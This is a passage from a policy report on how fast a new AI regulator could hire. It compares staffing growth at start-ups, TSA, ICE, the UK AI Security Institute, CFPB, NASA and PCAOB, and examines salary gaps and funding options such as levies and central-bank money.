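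Lee and Kim, both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used about 6.3 million job postings to infer when start-ups began to scale, since companies do not announce it. They dated the start of scaling from a company's first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup*. Start-ups that began to scale within six to twelve months of their founding were at least 20 percent more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal.

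That is a relative increase. If 30 in every 100 late scalers failed, for example, a 20 percent increase would mean that 36 in every 100 early scalers failed, and most would still survive.

The link between early scaling and failure may not be causal. Lee's investors told him to move fast and outpace his competitors, so he spent cash on expansion without a clear strategy, and his start-up failed. The early expansion may have caused the failure, or a company without a clear strategy may have been likely to fail at any speed. Overconfident founders may expand early and also make other mistakes. Crowded markets may force start-ups to expand early and also make them more likely to fail. A firm that begins to scale in its third year has also, by definition, survived its first two, and any comparison with earlier scalers has to allow for this.

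For a regulator, how the study measures scaling matters as much as the question of cause. A start-up that advertised for one manager in its eighth month counts as an early scaler, even if it then grew slowly. The study measures when expansion starts, so it provides little evidence on whether an organisation should grow by a factor of 1.5 or 3.

Agencies do face commitment risk, though. Suppose a regulator hires 150 specialists in biological-weapons testing in its first year, and Congress then gives that work to another department. The regulator now has the wrong staff and has lost the time its people spent recruiting and training them. Running a few trial reviews before hiring for a full programme would reduce that risk, but an agency with a two-year window can't spend long on trials.

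### One agency chosen in advance

The laboratories are in the comparison because they had already grown, while nobody yet knows how a new regulator will do. The following invented numbers give an idea of how much that matters.

If 5 percent of organisations double their headcount in any given year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of three doublings in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If an organisation that has just doubled instead has a 30 percent chance of doing so again, which is generous given the Swedish results, the chance is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45 percent, about one in 220. On the same assumption, the chance of two doublings in a row, which is closer to what a regulator with a two-year window would need, is 1.5 percent.

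In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations with 100 employees each, about five will double three times. If another 95 grow by 20 percent a year and the rest stand still, shrink or close, the share of growing firms is close to Eurostat's.

| What happens over three years | Organisations | Headcount of each at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5 | 800 |
| Grows by 20 percent a year | 95 | 173 |
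| Stays the same size | 600 | 100 |
| Shrinks by half | 200 | 50 |
| Closes | 100 | 0 |

A researcher who studied only the five famous successes would conclude that an organisation of 100 people can reach 800. The average size across all 1,000 organisations is about 90 people, and the typical one still has 100. Without other information, the best forecast for an agency chosen in advance is that it will hardly grow.

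Planners also have information about the particular regulator, which may have a large budget, a popular cause and a capable director. If these advantages made three doublings 20 times as likely as for the average organisation, the chance would rise from 0.45 percent to 9 percent. For a 50 percent chance, they would have to make three doublings about 110 times as likely.

That may be less absurd than it sounds, because the 1,000 organisations include many that never tried to grow. As Daunfeldt and Halvarsson note, most firms don't grow, and the owner of a dental practice may not want to. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 had the money and the intention to double every year, and that all five successes were among them. The success rate would then be one in four among those that tried, compared with one in 200 overall. Official statistics record how much firms grew but not how much they meant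 to, so they can't show which rate is closer to the truth for a regulator.

### What guaranteed money would change

Defenders of an ambitious target can also argue that a regulator should not be compared with these firms at all. A start-up faces market risk, the chance that too few customers will buy what it sells. Amazon warned investors in 2000 that it could not forecast its revenue accurately, that its costs were largely fixed and that it had already lost $882 million. The law assigns a regulator its work, and no competitor can take that work by offering a lower price. If the law also guaranteed its funding, the regulator could not run out of cash halfway through a hiring plan.

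Some evidence suggests that a lack of money is part of what stops firms from continuing to grow quickly. In *High-Growth Firms*, Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016) studied a large sample of Swedish limited companies between 2007 and 2010. They found that high-growth firms began with low profits and weak finances, which they suggest might explain why so few sustain their growth. If they are right, a well-funded agency would avoid one of the main causes of the low persistence rates. However, their evidence describes firms before they grew, so it cannot establish what would have happened if their funding had been guaranteed.

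Google shows roughly how fast an organisation grows when money isn't the constraint. Its net revenues rose elevenfold between 2001 and 2003, while its full-time staff rose less than sixfold. By the end of 2006 it had $11.2 billion in cash, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Google 4Q Earnings Nearly Triple* (2007). Google could have paid for many more people than it hired, and it could offer them shares and choose them as it liked. Its staff still grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year when it had a few hundred employees and 1.9 when it had a few thousand. Something other than money limited its growth, perhaps the supply of good candidates or the time its managers had for interviews and training, and a regulator would face the same limits with fewer advantages.

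Guaranteed funding is therefore a good reason to set aside the lowest base rates, but it doesn't justify treating Amazon or Anthropic as the normal case. US agencies that rely on annual appropriations also don't have guaranteed funding.

Protection from the market also makes a regulator's failures harder to see. A company that hires hundreds of people for a bad plan eventually runs out of money, and its failure becomes obvious. A regulator that did the same could carry on for years on a guaranteed budget, and its headcount would look like a success. Its overseers would need another way to check the quality of its reviews, such as having outside experts repeat a sample of them.

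## How fast public agencies have grown

At least one public agency has grown faster than any of the companies above. In 2002 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) recruited more than 50,000 airport screeners. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) grew at a lower rate than the laboratories, but it hired over 7,000 deportation officers in the year to June 2026. Both agencies could train recruits in weeks or months. Agencies that needed engineers, lawyers or bank examiners have generally grown more slowly than companies of a similar size, although the UK AI Security Institute may be an exception.

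These agencies were chosen for comparison because they grew unusually fast. That makes them a fair match for the laboratories, but a new agency shouldn't expect to grow as fast.

### The Transportation Security Administration

President Bush signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The law gave the agency a year to replace private contractors' screeners with federal ones at every commercial airport.

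TSA had one employee, its head, in December 2001 and 13 permanent staff in January 2002, as Gale Rossides, one of its first managers, recalled in Chief Learning Officer's *Transportation Security Administration*. By 13 July it had hired only 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it needed, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General calculated that TSA would have to hire 7,000 to 8,000 a month from July to October.

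TSA hired even faster. It had hired more than 44,000 people from 1.4 million candidates by the November deadline, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). It had added over 2,200 people a week since mid-July, compared with Anthropic's net gain of 64 a week in its latest year. Rossides put TSA's total staff at over 60,000 by the end of December.

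Congress had removed most of the usual obstacles to fast hiring. The founding law let the head of TSA appoint, pay, discipline and dismiss screeners without following the ordinary civil-service statutes. It required only 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, so a recruit could work at a checkpoint within a few weeks. Congress did cap the agency at 45,000 people, but TSA got around the limit by giving people five-year "temporary" posts, Fox News reported.

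TSA relied on outsiders for much of the organising. It borrowed executives from private companies, including a FedEx vice president who helped build the screener workforce, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). A contractor, NCS Pearson, ran the recruitment. Its contract started at $104 million, but the work cost nearly $600 million more, according to Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003).

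Part of the overrun came from hiring more people than planned. When TSA turned to Pearson, it expected to need about 30,000 screeners, at a cost of roughly $3,500 each. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which TSA joined in 2003, later put the number recruited at more than 56,000 (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2005). At $700 million in total, each one cost about $12,500. According to Government Executive's *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract* (2006), the inspector general attributed part of the increase to poor management but accepted that the new agency had lacked the staff to plan and supervise contracts.

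Background checks also suffered. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in a separate review that TSA and its contractors ran more than 360,000 checks, including up to four on each of 55,600 appointees and others on thousands of unsuccessful applicants. But many screeners started work before their checks were complete, and by mid-2003 TSA had dismissed about 1,200 people, only about 2 percent of the appointees, over problems in their records. The same error rate could do more harm at an AI regulator, because a single unsuitable employee might have access to a laboratory's most sensitive files.

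The growth lasted about a year. In 2003 TSA announced that it would cut 6,000 screener jobs, partly to get closer to the limit Congress had set.

### Immigration and Customs Enforcement

The recent growth of ICE, which enforces immigration law inside the United States, is harder to measure than TSA's. In January 2026 ICE announced that it had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents in less than a year, which would be a factor of 2.2.

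Federal personnel records show a smaller increase. ICE hired 7,114 employees of all kinds after 20 January 2025 and lost 1,746, for a net gain of 5,368, according to NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents*. About a quarter of the hires therefore replaced people who had left. These records stopped at the end of November, so they missed any December recruits (Michigan Public, 2026). Even with December included, ICE grew by only 30 percent in 2025, according to a calculation from the same database in MS NOW's *How the money in ICE’s ballooning budget could have been used*.

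ICE had a little over 20,000 staff in July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump wants to hire 10,000 new ICE agents. Is that goal doable?* (2025). By April 2026 it had 30,215, its acting head told Congress in *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget for the U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (Lyons, 2026). Lyons also said that ICE had hired over 1,800 lawyers, so unless the number of other support staff fell, the net gain in officers and agents was about 8,000, compared with the 12,000 ICE had announced.

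The hiring drive mainly targeted deportation officers, and the best count of them comes from a December 2026 report by the DHS inspector general. ICE hired 7,405 between July 2025 and June 2026, and 5,875 had finished training, according to ABC Color's *ICE defiende la formación de sus agentes* (2026). The report's figures, as given in CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring*, imply that about 9,800 deportation officers were active in June 2026. ICE had about 6,000 in August 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *We Spent Six Hours at ICE Training School. Here’s What We Learned*.

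| Staff counted | Period | Change | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and agents, as ICE announced | January 2025 to January 2026 | 10,000 to 22,000 | 2.2 |
| All staff, from personnel records | Calendar year 2025 | Up 30 percent | 1.3 |
| All staff, from testimony and press | July 2025 to April 2026 | Over 20,000 to 30,215 | About 1.7 |
| Active deportation officers | August 2025 to June 2026 | About 6,000 to 9,800 | About 1.8 |

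The better-supported figures all fall short of a doubling. In the last row, recent graduates made up nearly 60 percent of the 9,800 deportation officers, which leaves only about 4,000 longer-serving officers, compared with the earlier count of 6,000. Some may have left or been promoted, or the two counts may use different definitions of a deportation officer.

Even a factor of 1.8 is remarkable for ICE. In 2017, when President Trump had also ordered a large expansion, ICE hired 371 deportation officers and took an average of 173 days to hire each one, according to Government Executive figures cited by the Los Angeles Times. In the recent drive, it hired about 20 times as many in a year.

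Money made a large difference. The budget law of July 2025 included $8 billion for ICE hiring, according to Government Executive (2026). FedAgent's *ICE Says Workforce Has More Than Doubled in Past Year* reports that ICE offered signing bonuses of up to $50,000, helped with student loans, and used direct-hire authority. ICE also lowered the minimum age from 21 to 18 and dropped the upper limit of 40. Lyons said that ICE had received over 250,000 applications. It had received about 11,000 in 2017.

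### How ICE sped up training

Before the surge, ICE's academy had about 30 instructors. ICE planned to have 70, but it also shortened the basic course for recruits without police experience from about 72 days to 42. It dropped the five-week Spanish course and over a dozen practical exams, according to documents published by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office.

An academy with a fixed number of places can graduate about 70 percent more people a year if it shortens a course from 72 days to 42. Recruits with police experience used to train in person for 29 days, but ICE moved their course online, so they no longer needed places at the academy. The surge produced 2,253 graduates of the short course and 3,516 of the online one. The same people would have needed about 2.8 times as much time at the academy under the old rules.

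The online course was self-paced, and recruits could retake its exams as often as they liked. One passed an exam on the 32nd attempt. In a sample of 997 graduates, 82 percent finished in under ten days, 12 percent in under 24 hours and five in under two hours, ABC Color reports. When NBC News reported in 2025 that recruits were failing tests and background checks, DHS replied that experienced officers would make up over 85 percent of new hires, according to The Independent's *ICE recruits are showing up for training with disqualifying criminal backgrounds*. Experienced officers made up about 61 percent of the graduates the inspector general counted.

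### What investigators found at ICE

The inspector general concluded that the cuts had left officers less prepared, and he found no evidence that ICE had analysed the effects beforehand. Mother Jones' *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (2026) reports that an instructor called the new training a "catastrophic failure". DHS announced a return to the earlier standards in June 2026, and ICE later accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations, including compulsory extra training for officers who had taken the shorter courses. The surge saved less time than it seemed to, because ICE must now train many of those officers again.

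Vetting also failed to keep up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official in ICE's vetting operation complained that the agency made job offers before checking fingerprints, identity or credit. A supervisor warned in 2025 that the faster vetting broke federal rules, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training* (2026). The Star's *ICE struggles to vet recruits amid US immigration enforcement push* (2026) quotes a former official as saying that ICE had dismissed at least five trainees after learning that they had active arrest warrants. The inspector general has left vetting to a later report.

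The harm caused by the rapid hiring is harder to measure. According to Mother Jones, an officer hired during the surge who killed a 25-year-old man in July 2026 had years of court records describing abusive behaviour. But the officer who shot Renee Good in Minneapolis that January, in the case that drew the most criticism, had worked for Border Patrol and then ICE since 2007. Nobody appears to have compared complaints or shootings per officer between the new recruits and longer-serving officers. Court rulings on ICE mostly concern its arrests, detention and use of force rather than its hiring. In December 2025, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) asked GAO to review the hiring, but GAO doesn't seem to have published its findings yet.

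### The UK AI Security Institute

The agency most like a future AI regulator is much smaller. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million of initial funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests models and researches their risks, but it has no power to punish companies.

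When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed one researcher on frontier AI. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and passed 100 at some point in 2025. Because these figures are rounded, the growth rate is only approximate. Technical staff grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year if the institute reached 100 in May 2025, or about 2.1 if it took until December. Both rates meet the definition of hypergrowth, and Anthropic's 2.7 falls between them.

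The institute offered technical staff salaries of up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but well below what the laboratories pay. Many posts were for a fixed term of about two years, so researchers could join without planning a career in government. The institute recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities early on, which probably helped with later hiring because researchers like to work with people whose work they know. It could also offer researchers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish.

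It isn't clear which of these mattered most. The institute also had strong support from the prime minister in its first year, and many researchers were worried about AI risk and wanted to work on it in the public interest. A regulator that spent its time on inspections and penalties might attract fewer such researchers. It would also need lawyers and investigators, and the institute's record doesn't show how quickly an agency could hire them.

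### Who oversees frontier AI now

The other public bodies that deal with frontier AI are small too. CAISSI, the US testing centre, doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but its $10 million budget can hardly pay for more than a few dozen people. The UK institute's count of over 100 covers only technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025. The US "Super Intelligence Force" has no announced staff of its own. President Trump created it on 4 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the four members named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* all hold other government posts. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes it as a coordinating task force with 120 days to write a report, so it will probably borrow any staff it needs from other agencies.

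### The public and private records side by side

The table adds NASA (the US space agency) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders. The figures for both are rounded and exclude contractors.

| Organisation | Staff counted | Period | Headcount | Annual growth factor | How long fast growth lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | All, mostly screeners | January to December 2002 | 13 to over 60,000 | Not meaningful | One year, then cuts |
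| ICE | Deportation officers | August 2025 to June 2026 | About 6,000 to 9,800 | 1.8 | About a year so far |
| NASA | All, many of them engineers and scientists | Mid-1960 to mid-1963 | About 10,200 to 29,900 | 1.4 | Three years |
| CFPB | All, many of them lawyers and examiners | September 2011 to September 2013 | About 660 to 1,340 | 1.4 | Two years |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff | May 2024 to 2025 | Over 30 to over 100 | 2.1 to 3.3 | About two years |
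| Anthropic | All | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7 | Nearly four years |
| OpenAI | All | Start of 2024 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.2 | Over two years |
| Google | All | End of 2001 to end of 2006 | 284 to 10,674 | 2.1 | Five years |

TSA's growth factor would be in the thousands because the agency started with 13 people, so its hiring rate is a more useful measure. No company in the table comes close to that rate, which supports the claim that an agency can hire faster than private companies when it can train recruits in weeks. TSA also had unusual advantages. Airports already had checkpoints and working procedures, and after September 11 hardly anyone in Congress would have objected to the cost.

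ICE is a more ordinary test of the same claim, and the result is mixed. It grew by a factor of 1.8, well below Amazon's 3.6 in 1999, when many of Amazon's recruits probably worked in warehouses. But Amazon began that year with about 2,100 people, while ICE began its surge with 6,000 deportation officers. Google grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from a base of about 3,000. By that standard, ICE roughly matched a fast-growing company of its size, but it later had to repeat training.

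The difference between public and private growth is easier to see among organizations with skilled staff. The CFPB had about 660 people in September 2011, and Google had 682 at the end of 2002, which is the closest match in the two records. Two years after those dates, Google had 3,021 people, more than twice the CFPB's total of about 1,340. Anthropic also grew much faster than the CFPB from a base of 940.

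NASA's record supports the same conclusion, although it was already a large organisation in 1960. It also gained about 4,700 people that July by taking over the US Army's rocket team. Counting them in the starting figure lowers its annual growth factor from 1.4 to about 1.3. The factor was only about 1.1 in the three years after 1963. NASA expanded mostly through contractors. The number of contractor employees working for it rose from about 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, a factor of 1.6 a year. A count of NASA's own staff therefore excludes most of the people who worked on the Moon landing.

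The UK institute is the only one of these agencies that recruited AI specialists, the scarcest staff, and it grew about as fast as the laboratories. But it was tiny, and growing from 30 technical staff to 100 took a net gain of only 70 people, which a few good recruiters with a persuasive case could achieve. Anthropic was also small at the start of 2023, but it has more than doubled every year since. No public body has yet tried to employ thousands of frontier AI specialists.

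The scarcity of experts therefore can't fully explain the gap, which on this evidence appears when an agency already has several hundred skilled people and needs to keep growing. A small agency may be able to double its expert staff each year for a year or two, but an agency the size of the early CFPB has grown only about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 2.1- to 2.7-fold for the companies in the table.

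These figures rest on very few cases, and the CFPB and NASA recruited in labour markets quite different from today's market for AI researchers. The records also don't show whether an agency was unable to hire faster or didn't want to. An agency usually stops growing when it reaches its approved size. The CFPB might have grown faster if it had planned for 3,000 people, but its headcount alone can't show whether it would have.

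## Pay and the budget behind it

Laboratories advertise research posts at base salaries that start at about one and a half times the General Schedule's ceiling. The gap is smaller for policy posts, and one OpenAI range starts below the ceiling. Higher pay would help a regulator recruit, but it would use a fixed budget faster, so a plan to raise pay needs to include a way to fund it.

### The gap in cash pay

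The ceiling for 2026 is $197,200. By law it equals Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, 2026). It is $2,000 higher than in 2025, in line with the 1.0 percent general increase in OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

Agencies with their own pay tables can run into the same limit. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, puts some of its staff in broad bands instead of grades, but the top band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also stops at $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, pays $197,200 at each of the last three steps of its highest grade in the Dallas area, according to its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Without the limit, the usual interval between steps would put the last one at about $209,000.

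The laboratories advertise for several kinds of work that a regulator would need. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* involves work on AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026) is partly a sales job, since it combines testing new models with helping large customers use them. Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* and OpenAI's *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs* cover policy and technical standards, and OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* manages the company's relations with government testers. The closest public equivalent is *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a post at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

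| Post | Employer | Advertised salary | Multiple of the US ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on automating AI research | OpenAI | $295,000 to $445,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Applied AI research engineer | Anthropic | $300,000 to $400,000 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Lead for government cyber tests | OpenAI | $252,000 to $342,000 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Public policy adviser | Anthropic | $265,000 to $295,000 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
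| Technical standards specialist | OpenAI | $171,000 to $280,000 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Frontier assessment at CAISSI | NIST | $121,785 to $197,200 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

These figures exclude shares, which widen the gap. Some researchers also earn much more cash than advertised. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*, citing visa filings, reports that OpenAI's research scientists earn between $245,000 and $685,000. The top figure is about three and a half times the ceiling.

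A regulator's growth can make its own recruitment harder. OpenAI, for example, created the cyber post in response to government orders for more national-security testing, and wants someone with a high-level security clearance and experience of testing systems by attacking them. CAISSI needs people with the same background. If the government adds testers, the companies will want more people to deal with them, and both will recruit from the same small group.

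In Britain, the AI Security Institute pays most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. It exceeds normal civil-service pay by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top level. The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, which is about £21,600 a year at the top level, compared with about £42,000 if the whole £145,000 counted.

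Anthropic has advertised an engineering post at £250,000 to £270,000. The British institute's top salary is 58 percent of the bottom of that range, while the American pay ceiling is 67 percent of the bottom of OpenAI's research range. The posts don't match exactly, but on this comparison the American limit is no worse a handicap than the British one, and the British institute still more than tripled its technical staff within two years. The pay ceiling therefore can't be the main reason CAISI is so small.

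The EU's AI Office offers most of its technical recruits less. EU Jobs, a listings site, gives monthly pay of €4,449 to €5,034 for contract staff in the grade the office uses for technology specialists, or about €53,000 to €60,000 a year. Experienced recruits can start higher on the scale. EU staff also pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels get an extra allowance, so their take-home pay compares better than their gross pay does. In late 2024, the Commission advertised the office's most senior technical post, lead scientific adviser, at roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or up to about €180,000 a year.

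US agencies can pay somewhat more than the ceiling. They can offer a recruitment bonus, normally worth up to 25 percent of salary for each year of promised service, for up to four years. An engineer on $197,200 could then receive $246,500 a year, which would close half the gap to OpenAI's lowest research salary. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" for up to 800 posts across the government, usually up to $228,000 and in exceptional cases more. An agency could use either without a new law, but it would have to pay for it from its existing budget.

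### Hiring ahead of income

Raising the pay of 100 technical staff from the ceiling to $370,000, the middle of OpenAI's research range, would cost about $17 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on personnel every day in the first half of 2026, by EconoTimes' figures. It is also 1.7 times CAISI's entire budget, which has stayed the same since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That budget would cover 50 salaries at the ceiling but only 27 at $370,000, so raising pay without raising the budget would make the agency smaller.

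A laboratory can hire people before it has earned the money to pay them. Investors cover the difference because they expect the new staff to increase revenue later. Amazon more than tripled its headcount in 1999 while losing money. If the revenue doesn't arrive, a company can raise more money or dismiss people. A US agency can't borrow against future work, and an official who commits money that Congress has not appropriated breaks the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

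A yearly budget also delays growth when Congress passes it late. Suppose an agency has 100 people, each of whom costs $300,000 including benefits and office space, and plans to double in a year by hiring at a steady pace. Its average headcount will be 150, so it needs $45 million. But Congress misses its deadline, and a stopgap law holds spending at the old rate of $30 million a year for six months. During that time, the agency can pay only its existing staff. When Congress approves the full $45 million, the agency has enough money to carry out the plan but only six months to hire 100 people, so it has to recruit at twice the planned speed.

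If the agency manages this, its 200 staff will cost $60 million over the following year, so Congress must raise the budget by a third just to keep them. A manager who isn't sure of that increase has good reason to stop hiring early.

The EU is similarly cautious. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts over 2027, mostly for technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff to help enforce the AI Act. All the posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. The contracts run for one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. If the office still has about 125 staff, as it did in 2025, filling every post would give it a growth factor of 1.3. The factor would be lower if the office has grown since.

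CAISI's budget may soon grow faster. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give it $20 million a year, though bills of this kind usually only permit spending, and a separate law must supply the money. Obernolte told a House hearing that the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. According to NIST (2026), the centre's frontier assessment and partnerships teams were not hiring at the end of September. NIST gave no reason, but a flat budget would be a plausible one.

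The British institute is larger than CAISI mainly because it has more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. The funding gap is even wider, so the institute can also spend more per employee, including on computing power.

### Levies, fees and central-bank money

Congress could fund a regulator in other ways, and some existing agencies already work like this.

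| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Example | Effect on political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress, every year | CAISSI | Congress can cut the budget or forbid particular work |
| Fees that Congress must still appropriate | Congress, every year | NRC | Almost the same, but taxpayers bear little of the cost |
| Fees that the agency spends directly | The agency, within limits in law | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator | Congress has no yearly vote, and regulated firms may gain influence |
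| Levy that another agency approves | The supervising agency | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Much of the control passes to the supervising agency |
| Central-bank earnings | The agency, up to a ceiling in law | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Congress must pass a new law to cut the money |

The yearly vote gives Congress detailed control. Starting in 2015, for example, it used spending bills for several years to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from finishing a rule on disclosing companies' political spending. Supporters of independent funding want to prevent this kind of interference. Opponents reply that voters can hold Congress to account but not a regulator, and that a regulator with secure funding can ignore legitimate criticism.

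Charging the industry doesn't by itself settle that dispute. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. A similar levy would make a larger AI regulator easier to defend to taxpayers, but it wouldn't protect the regulator from a stopgap spending law.

Fees can speed up hiring when the companies that pay them also want faster decisions. From 1992, the Food and Drug Administration charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines and used the money to hire about 600 more reviewers over five years. Review times fell. Congress renews the fees every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry, and critics argue that this gives drug companies too much say over how the agency works. AI laboratories would have a similar reason to pay if they couldn't release a model without a review.

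An AI regulator would depend on very few companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former bank regulator, received 12 to 15 percent of its income from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress abolished the agency two years later. If five laboratories paid for an AI regulator in proportion to their size, the largest might supply 30 or 40 percent of its budget. Lawmakers could limit that laboratory's influence by setting the fee formula in law, so that no company could negotiate its share or reduce it by threatening to leave.

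The EU charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, but limits the fee to 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide annual net income. Some large platforms that reported losses therefore paid nothing. A levy on AI developers' profits could likewise raise nothing from a large laboratory that loses money. Charging by revenue or by the computing power used in training would avoid this. In September 2025 the EU's General Court also annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A new regulator that planned its hiring around a levy would need to allow for such a lawsuit.

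Britain already funds many regulators through levies. The Financial Conduct Authority charges the firms it supervises and sets its own salaries outside the civil service. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and cannot charge firms or set its own salaries.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the CFPB in July 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce the rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. It gave the bureau both better pay and independent funding, so the bureau's record is a good test of what the two can achieve together.

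The law required the bureau to match the pay and benefits of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of using the General Schedule. Within a few years, its best-paid staff earned more than $200,000, while the General Schedule stopped below $160,000. Managers could also point to the Federal Reserve when critics complained about salaries. An AI regulator would have more trouble finding a suitable agency to match, because no public body pays AI researchers as well as the laboratories do.

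The bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve, which earns most of its income from interest on the bonds it holds. The director asks for what the bureau needs, up to a limit, and Congress doesn't vote on the request. The limit was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, with slightly lower percentages in the first two years. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2, ruling that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The ruling suggests that Congress could legally give an AI regulator standing funding too.

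| End of September | CFPB headcount (rounded) | Growth factor over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 660 | Not meaningful |
| 2012 | 970 | 1.5 |
| 2013 | 1,340 | 1.4 |
| 2014 | 1,440 | 1.1 |
| 2015 | 1,530 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 1,650 | 1.1 |

Some of the first 660 staff transferred from other regulators, which gave the bureau examiners who already knew the work. After that, its staff never came close to doubling in a year, although it had the money to hire more people. In fiscal 2012 it drew about $343 million from the Federal Reserve and could have drawn about $548 million. The $205 million difference could have paid for several hundred more people, even after the cost of offices and computers.

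Political opposition probably held the bureau back more than its budget did. Opponents couldn't cut the budget, but in 2011, 44 Republican senators promised to block any nominee for director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure, including its funding. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without the Senate's consent in January 2012, and the Senate didn't confirm him until July 2013. Until Cordray arrived, the bureau couldn't use some of its powers over lenders that were not banks, so it had less reason to hire people to supervise them.

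That protection has since weakened. In July 2025 Congress cut the funding limit from 12 to 6.5 percent. The Trump administration also tried to dismiss most of the staff. In early 2026 the bureau was still open, largely because of court orders. Its acting director had asked the Federal Reserve for more money only after a judge rejected his claim that the Fed had no earnings to give.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

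The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does not have to follow either the General Schedule pay scale or the government's hiring rules, because it is legally a private non-profit corporation and its employees are not civil servants. Congress set it up in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is funded by a levy on stockbrokers and on listed companies, which pay roughly in proportion to their market value. Most of the levy comes from the audit firms' clients, so the board doesn't depend on the firms it inspects for its funding. An AI regulator could similarly charge large business users of AI as well as the laboratories. The board's annual budget doubled from about $68 million in 2003 to about $136 million in 2005, and its staff grew from almost nobody to several hundred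 within about three years.

The law required the board to pay salaries comparable with those in private industry. By the early 2020s, its chair earned about $673,000 a year and the other four members about $547,000 each. The chair's salary was more than three times that of the head of the SEC, which supervises the board, and higher than the president's salary of $400,000.

The board remained under political control despite its non-profit status. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, levy and rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down the rules that made its members hard to remove. The SEC replaced the entire board in 2018 and removed its chair in 2021. A change of administration can therefore affect the board quickly, even though Congress doesn't vote on its budget.

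High pay didn't stop some PCAOB staff from wanting to work for the firms they inspected. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over leaked lists of planned inspections and cheating on training exams. The lists came from PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG or hoped to. An AI inspector with advance knowledge of a test could similarly leak it to a laboratory, so a regulator would need restrictions on later employment as well as good salaries.

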